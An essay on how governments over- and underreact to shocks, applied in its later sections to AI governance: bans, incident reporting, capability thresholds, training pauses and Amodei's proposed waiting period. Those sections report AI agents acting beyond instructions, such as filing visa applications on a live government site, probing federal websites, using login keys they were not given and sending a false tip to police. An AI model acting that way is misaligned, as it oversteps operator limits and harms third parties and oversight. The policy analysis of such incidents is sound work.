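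Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports that Spaniards avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004, but car travel and fatal accidents did not increase. After the London bombings of 2005, fewer people took the underground and more had bicycle accidents. Government measures can contribute to such accidents, though they don't cause all of them. Mueller and Stewart attribute 2,300 American deaths by the end of 2003 to fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening combined. Only the deaths caused by screening result from the policy, and the figure doesn't count them separately.

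### Dangerous dogs and thalidomide

Britain passed its Dangerous Dogs Act within months of several savage attacks in 1991, and the House of Commons dealt with the bill in a single day. The Act banned breeding or selling four types of dog, including the pit bull terrier, and required courts to have many banned dogs destroyed until Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997. Other dogs cause most bites, and a comparison of patients at one emergency department before and after the Act showed no sign that bites had declined. Officials could have known in 1991 that banning a few types would not prevent most bites, though supporters can answer that the ban was aimed at rare fatal attacks, which a study of ordinary bites would miss.

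A scandal over the sedative thalidomide led to a well-regarded US law. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Congress still passed amendments in 1962 that required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that new drugs work, in addition to proving that they are safe.

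Most health experts now regard that requirement as basic. The FDA also applied it to drugs approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments did more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

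Peltzman was right to count the medicines that patients never got or got late, because the people harmed by those losses and delays are hard to identify. His estimate is less certain, since introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. It also undervalues the evidence the law required if doctors in the 1960s couldn't easily tell which drugs worked. The law probably delayed some good medicines, but a requirement that produces reliable information about every new drug has benefits that are hard to see in the first decade.

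### The delay over COVID-19

By 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, governments knew that a new coronavirus was spreading between people and that China had locked down a city of 11 million. Most Western governments did little for another month. Officials didn't yet know how deadly the virus was, but some useful measures were cheap. If a pandemic would cost a country $300 billion, and spending $1 billion on tests and protective equipment would avoid 5% of that loss, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 7%.

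Britain imposed its lockdown on 23 March 2020. When infections double every three and a half days, waiting a week quadruples the number of people already infected when a measure begins. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Critics object that such models attribute to the law the effect of people already staying at home. Lockdowns also did great damage to schooling and incomes. There is therefore a stronger case that governments underreacted by neglecting cheap preparations in February than by locking down too late.

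Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. It had set up an epidemic command center after the 2003 SARS outbreak, so its response is also an example of a government learning well from a shock. As an island, though, it could control its borders more easily than most countries.

Governments accused of overreacting to one shock may prepare too little for the next. France bought 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild, and critics ridiculed its health minister for the purchase. Over the next decade, the country let its stock of surgical masks fall from about a billion to little more than 100 million. Cost-cutting and changes in who was responsible for the stock also contributed to the decline.

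### Why governments do little and then a lot

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that governments ignore most signals because they can attend to only a few problems at once and established interests resist change. Pressure then builds until it forces a large change. Budgets fit this pattern. Most yearly changes in a program's spending are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate changes are rarer than a bell curve would predict.

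This makes overreaction harder to identify. Suppose the right level of spending on a growing danger rises by $10 million a year, but a government adjusts only when the gap reaches $50 million. After five years, it will raise spending by $50 million in response to an event that justified only $10 million by itself. The increase looks five times too large, but the new level is correct. A response should therefore be judged by whether the resulting policy fits the danger, rather than by whether the change is proportionate to the event.

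Events also differ in how much attention they attract. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studies "focusing events", sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Their effect on policy depends partly on whether an organized group is ready to use the attention. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, which had grown out of hearings on prices and monopoly. That is why a scandal over safety produced a law about effectiveness. The German closures likewise revived an existing plan. In the swine flu case, Neustadt and Fineberg blame seven or eight converging "personal agendas", such as a senior official's wish to promote vaccination in general.

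Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe how public alarm can reinforce itself in an "availability cascade". People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and hearing others discuss it makes examples easier to recall. Some people then come to believe the danger is serious because many others seem to believe it, while others hide their doubts to avoid disapproval. Activists and companies can deliberately start or speed up the process. A cascade can also spread justified alarm, so finding one doesn't show that the danger is small.

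The swine flu meeting at the White House on 24 March 1976 shows how doubts can stay hidden. Ford asked the scientists whether to proceed, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, nobody spoke, and he offered to hear doubts in private. One expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was real. Ford took the unanimous vote as strong evidence, but some scientists had rehearsed their parts with Sencer or thought the decision was already made, so their votes were not independent judgments.

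Maor's *Policy overreaction* (2012) adds overconfidence as a cause. According to LSE's blog, he uses "overreaction" for a policy that imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and "underreaction" for one whose net benefit is too small. A single response can be both, for example if a government spends heavily on airports and neglects ports.

*Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2019) argues that leaders sometimes choose a disproportionate response on purpose. A central bank might promise more support than a crisis seems to need because a smaller promise would not stop the panic. If so, a cost-benefit study should count the reduced panic as a benefit. Visible airport security, for instance, could save lives by persuading people to fly instead of drive, even if it caught no terrorists. But it would have the opposite effect if long lines led more travelers to drive, so a leader's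 intention to reassure the public isn't enough to justify the cost.

### Which cases become famous

Most shocks may not lead to a large response. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. They compared the number and severity of floods, storms and other natural hazards in each country from 2007 to 2011 with that country's own history, then examined how its disaster policies had changed by 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more or worse disasters than usual made no more progress than the others and, if anything, slightly less.

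The governments graded their own progress on a five-point scale, which may have hidden real differences. Because the study measured improvements in planning and preparation, it would not have detected a bad law passed in haste. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that a disaster normally leads a government to act. Nohrstedt and colleagues found large differences between countries with similar experiences. Chile, for example, reported far more progress than Japan.

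The famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 shocks lead to a large response, and 30 of those responses do more harm than good. If researchers study 60% of the harmful responses but only 10% of the sound ones, the literature will contain 18 harmful cases and 7 sound ones. A reader will conclude that 72% of large responses are harmful, when the true figure is 30%. The 900 shocks without a large response will hardly appear, although governments may have seriously underreacted to some of them.

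Luck also affects the sample. The swine flu program is famous because the pandemic never came. The advisers themselves put the chance of that outcome at 80% to 98%, so it is weak evidence about whether they chose well. If the virus had returned in November, the same decision might now be a standard example of foresight.

### What the costly responses had in common

In all these cases, officials paid too little attention to the harm their response could do. Nobody warned Ford about serious side effects. Germany's coal plants polluted the air, higher electricity prices in Japan discouraged heating, and American airport screening led some travelers to drive instead of fly. These harms were spread over many people who didn't know the policy had hurt them, while everyone could picture the disaster it was meant to prevent.

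Officials also tended to make commitments without saying what evidence would change them. Sencer combined a decision about eggs, which had to be made within two weeks, with a decision about injections, which could have waited until autumn. Germany turned a temporary shutdown into a permanent one, and the US kept adding to its security spending without properly testing what the spending achieved.

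The comparison is too weak to prove that either feature causes bad policy. The 1962 drug law had both, since Congress gave little weight to the harm from delayed medicines and made the change permanent, yet most experts think it worked. The comparison also covers only seven cases, counting Germany and Japan separately, and anyone looking for patterns in them already knows how they ended. If a feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it has a 1 in 128 chance of appearing in all five costly responses and neither of the other two. Someone who considered 50 such features would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck.

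The evidence about neglected side effects is stronger than this count suggests, because some of it doesn't depend on comparing the seven cases. Researchers identified the particular coal plants that replaced Germany's lost nuclear power, and doctors found the paralysis among people who had received the vaccine. No comparable measurement exists of what planning a review would have saved.

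## Policy responses that can be scaled up or withdrawn

Germany permanently closed reactors two months after Fukushima, and most Western governments did little for a month after the World Health Organization's warning about COVID-19. Officials can guard against both mistakes by starting with a measure that is quick to impose and easy to lift, and by stating beforehand what would make them tighten or drop it.

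| Time after the shock | Task | What to put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Stop any harm that is still going on and secure the evidence | Who can end each emergency step |
| First two weeks | Find out what happened and who else is exposed | The rival explanations, with a probability for each |
| Weeks 2 to 8 | Choose a temporary measure and set a review date | Its cost, and which findings would extend, tighten or end it |
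| Months 3 to 12 | Make a lasting rule or let the measure lapse | What the measure changed, compared with what she expected |

Containment might mean cutting off an agent's network access or cancelling stolen passwords. A policymaker should prefer steps she can reverse within hours, because she knows least at this stage. Fact-gathering has to start the same day, because companies routinely overwrite their logs.

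The review date should fall just after the best evidence arrives. If a laboratory study takes ten weeks, policymakers who review the measure at six weeks will renew it without knowing the results, and those who wait a year could leave a bad measure in place for nine months too long. They also have to decide what happens if nobody acts by that date. Letting the measure lapse is a good default if the government could reimpose it in a day, as with a block on a website, but a bad one for a limit on releasing open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model released during the gap.

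### Whether expiry dates lead to review

An expiry date limits overreaction only if legislators seriously review the law before renewing it, and they often don't. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting those powers for a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law.

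One of the two remaining Patriot Act provisions eventually got a real review. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was using it to collect the records of most Americans' phone calls. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote, but Congress had renewed it several times before the public knew how the NSA was using it.

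Laws can also expire without much review. The US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004 because Congress never held a decisive vote on extending it. Government-commissioned research had found the ban's effects hard to measure.

Texas has had better results. A commission with its own staff examines each state agency about every 12 years, and the state has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977. But several other states adopted similar laws in the 1970s and later dropped them, partly because the reviews took so much work. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often expiry dates work, but they suggest that an official who sets a date should also staff and fund the review.

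### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In mid-April the authority listed changes for OpenAI to make by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making most of them.

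In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the ban's effect on programmers by comparing the daily output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches and network data suggested that many people had found ways around the block. If the estimate is right, the Italian programmers each lost about one day's work because of the ban.

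In their 2024 analysis of more than 36,000 users, however, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short run without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Even the direction of the effect therefore depends on the programmers' experience, and neither analysis covers students, translators or other users.

The ban worked well as a temporary measure. It took effect quickly, the authority published within two weeks the conditions for lifting it, and it ended once OpenAI had met most of them. It was less useful for containing harm, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The remaining complaints were about practices that had gone on for months, and a formal demand with a deadline might have changed those without a ban. Other European authorities investigated the same complaints while ChatGPT stayed online.

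### The ban on nudification apps

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its AI model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January 2026 and lifted the block 12 days later, after X added restrictions.

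The European Union chose a permanent rule and took longer. It amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply on 2 December 2026. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

A permanent ban is easier to defend here than after most shocks. The evidence was a very large number of cases, so nobody needed a study to find out whether the danger was real, as the official in the earlier example did. Victims can't take back an image once it has spread, and society loses almost nothing of value if the apps disappear. The ban's weakness is the 11-month delay, during which people in Europe depended on older laws and on X's own restrictions. The ban also can't do much about someone who runs a downloaded image model at home.

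### Incident reports

A reporting duty requires companies to tell an agency about failures within a set time. It can make officials less likely to underreact, by warning them before a fault spreads, and less likely to overreact, by showing them that an alarming case is rare. The agency also needs to know how many agent sessions there were to judge whether a case is rare.

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government site, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, Hoefer reports, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Demanding reports before settling how companies should file them was reasonable as an emergency step, but no one can enforce the requirement until "immediately" is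 defined.

The next day, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, in that order. For example, companies should build ways to shut agents down quickly, preserve evidence, and verify that containment works before letting agents resume.

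The agencies' definitions may outlast the practices. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, and a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving doesn't in itself count as a control incident, which helps separate misuse from malfunction. But the agencies left a severity scale for future work, and until they supply one, two companies with the same logs could report very different numbers.

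In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but developers are free to skip that step, so victims can't rely on it.

Making the practices compulsory would not fix every gap. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. If the 15 days ran from detection, Anthropic could have met such a limit when its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company notified the police in early October, soon after noticing the tip but more than two months after the model sent it. Such a rule would favor companies that search their logs slowly, so developers should also be required to search their logs.

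Companies may also hesitate to report failures candidly because, as Hoefer points out, a frank report that would help prevent the next failure could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have reported close calls to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. The system excludes accidents and crimes. Reports of AI near-misses could get similar protection, while victims of actual harm would keep their right to sue.

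### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a test result in advance. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must ensure that users can't easily get this help from it. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that people who disagree about when such abilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond when they do.

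The commitment requires little beyond testing and preparation if the ability never arrives, and it gives the company a plan if the ability arrives early. The commitment can still fail if the test misses the ability, the safeguard isn't ready, or the company changes its mind. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its policy to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

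A company can also act on a result it isn't sure about. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against helping to make weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out.

### A trigger with numbers

Take a made-up test, scored from 0 to 100, of how much a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. Harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, both with a standard deviation of 10 on a bell curve. A model that reaches the threshold can't go on sale until its developer adds stronger safeguards. A false alarm wastes $100 million through delay. A miss costs $1.5 billion, which is the expected damage the safeguards would have prevented, less their cost. The official thinks that 10% of new models are dangerous, so the expected cost of errors per model is

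0.9 × false alarm rate × $100 million + 0.1 × miss rate × $1,500 million

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2% | $48 million |
| 55 | 31% | 7% | $38 million |
| 57 | 24% | 10% | $36 million |
| 60 | 16% | 16% | $38 million |
| 65 | 7% | 31% | $52 million |
| 70 | 2% | 50% | $77 million |

Without a test, requiring the safeguards for every model would cost $90 million per model, and requiring them for none would cost $150 million. The best threshold is about 57. Choosing 55 or 60 instead would add little cost, so officials don't need to spend months debating the exact number.

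At a threshold of 57, about 71% of the alarms will be false, because there are nine harmless models for each dangerous one. The trigger is still right, since a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm. But an official who hasn't explained this beforehand may lose political support for the trigger after two or three false alarms.

The threshold also lets her adjust policy in proportion to changes in her forecast, rather than choose between a ban and no action. If she had thought only 2% of new models were dangerous, the best threshold would have been about 66. A shock that raises her estimate to 10% is a reason to lower the threshold by nine points, and reassuring evidence later is a reason to raise it again.

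She can lower the expected cost by testing in two stages. Suppose a slower second test is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, errs independently of the first, and costs $10 million in delay. If she lowers the first threshold to 50, briefly holds any model that fails the first test, and requires the safeguards only if it also fails the second, the expected cost drops from $36 million to $28 million.

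This depends on the test measuring what models can actually do. If testers fail to draw out the full abilities of dangerous models, so that these models score 60 on average instead of 70, the share of them missed at a threshold of 57 rises to 38%. The expected cost rises to $79 million, only slightly less than that of requiring the safeguards for every model.

### Staged release and outside evaluation

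In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, watching for misuse between releases. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release (Parekh, 2026, *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*). It gave the model first to selected organizations that could use it to find and fix software flaws.

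Small early stages usually miss rare harms. If a serious failure happens once in a million sessions, a stage with 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while one with three million has about a 95% chance. Trusted early users are also the least likely to attempt misuse. Staged release protects best against common faults, and it protects only while the developer can still withdraw access.

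Outside evaluators can check results that a company would prefer to interpret favorably, but they may fail if the company chooses and pays them. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. Someone also needs the power to act on what evaluators find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

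Someone also has to build the institutions that would carry out the evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal from OpenAI and finds that it specifies how to override state laws far more fully than it specifies the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. If a legislature passed the whole proposal, companies could be protected from state laws years before the testing starts.

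Europe's AI Act has a different gap. Parekh, drawing on The New York Times, notes that it largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face. A trigger that applies only at release would have missed the break-in too.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in and shifted resources toward safety, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

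Both pauses were quick and easy to reverse, which is right for containment while the cause is unclear. The second pause seems defensible even though the incidents on federal websites don't appear to have exposed any nonpublic information, because OpenAI was still reviewing what had happened and a short pause does fairly little harm to a company with its resources.

The condition for resuming is weaker. OpenAI only had to be "confident", with no specified test or outside judge, so it could have resumed after a week or a year without breaking its word. A company that stops alone also falls behind its rivals, which gives it a strong incentive to decide quickly that it is confident. The US government offered no help with that problem, and President Trump told reporters that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

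A better version would name the faults to fix, such as agents finding and using login keys they weren't given, and specify a test for an outside evaluator to run before training resumes. NIST recommended something similar in the practices it published three weeks later.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The government's approach to AI and encryption was more active but less open. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. Faisal adds that the request was already weeks old by early December and came before rumors of a broken cipher spread online. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were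 adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks.

Restricting access is a good first step, because a company can't withdraw an attack it has published. The case for pausing the research is less clear. A pause would reduce the chance of a leak, but it would also delay the discovery of weak systems that need replacing, and it would bind only two American companies.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's effort to a secret regulatory regime. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since describing a weakness can help an attacker. But a government can keep a method secret and still publish the terms of a restriction, including its end date and who can appeal. If it doesn't publish them, outsiders can't tell a temporary measure from one that will quietly become permanent, as the phone records program did.

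Poor coordination also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before officials and the companies issued matching statements.

Organizations that follow the advice to replace old encryption quickly also need a hedge against flaws in the new encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind the new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. An organization can run an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. This is slightly slower, but it protects against overreacting to either discovery.

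The review group could also publish its estimate of how much computing power the best known attack needs, without publishing the attack. Governments could use each large drop in that estimate as a trigger for earlier deadlines.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he followed with an outline for a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes its five parts:

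- risk assessments whenever a leading company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
- mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training as well as release
- evaluators inside the companies, modeled on bank supervisors
- a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one
- capability thresholds that stop a model unless its safety and security have kept pace

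The fifth part is an if-then commitment with the force of law. The fourth, which is newer, addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The effect of a wait depends on how much better the new model is. Researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime, so if the new model would make research k times as fast, the wait costs

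days of waiting × (1 − 1/k)

in research at the new pace.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This is attractive because the rule burdens companies little when a new model is a small improvement and most when it is a large one, which is when evaluators most need time. It limits overreaction without requiring anyone to predict how fast AI will improve. But someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the agency measures the total gain since the last wait.

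Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the first phase of training its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competition and pressure from investors. The company says the training delay freed staff to work on security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but it at least shows that Anthropic used the time.

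The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, and he grants the optimistic assumption that no progress happens during the waits. The waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. If each generation doubled the speed of research and the old models kept working, each wait would set research back by seven days at the new pace instead of 14. Under the 90-day version of the law, even the optimistic calculation gives about a year and a half.

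Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop entirely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. They disagree about the size of the risk, a question a waiting period can't settle. A waiting period is useful only if evaluators can learn something during it that would lead someone to stop the next model, and if the agency can extend it after a bad result.

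### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the many companies that build small custom models can't absorb the fixed costs that big laboratories can.

Fixed compliance costs do generally burden small companies more than large ones. A cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.04% for one with sales of $50 billion. But Amodei's outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's June framework, which had similar aims, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according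 to Quartz (2026). Most of the small models Sacks describes would be exempt. The burden would fall hardest on a challenger that had just passed the thresholds, and lawmakers could reduce it by phasing in the duties or paying for the first evaluations.

VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A threshold that fully exempts small developers cannot cover the dangers their models create, so the agency should be able to move the threshold when tests show that smaller models have become dangerous.

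Amodei has an interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who wants regulation himself, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company gains from a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions. But Amodei also makes proposals that a company mainly seeking protection would usually oppose. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

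Congressman Sam Liccardo has proposed a bill that would protect companies from liability under state law if they match the industry's best safety practices, which a federal center would identify. The center would raise the standard as practices improved, whereas a fixed rule might become outdated. But the standard would depend on what companies already do, so it wouldn't cover a danger that all of them neglected.

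In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks also said of the wider reaction to AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right, a permanent licensing system would be a serious mistake, but a two-year waiting rule that expires unless Congress renews it would be a much smaller one. By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed neither measure.
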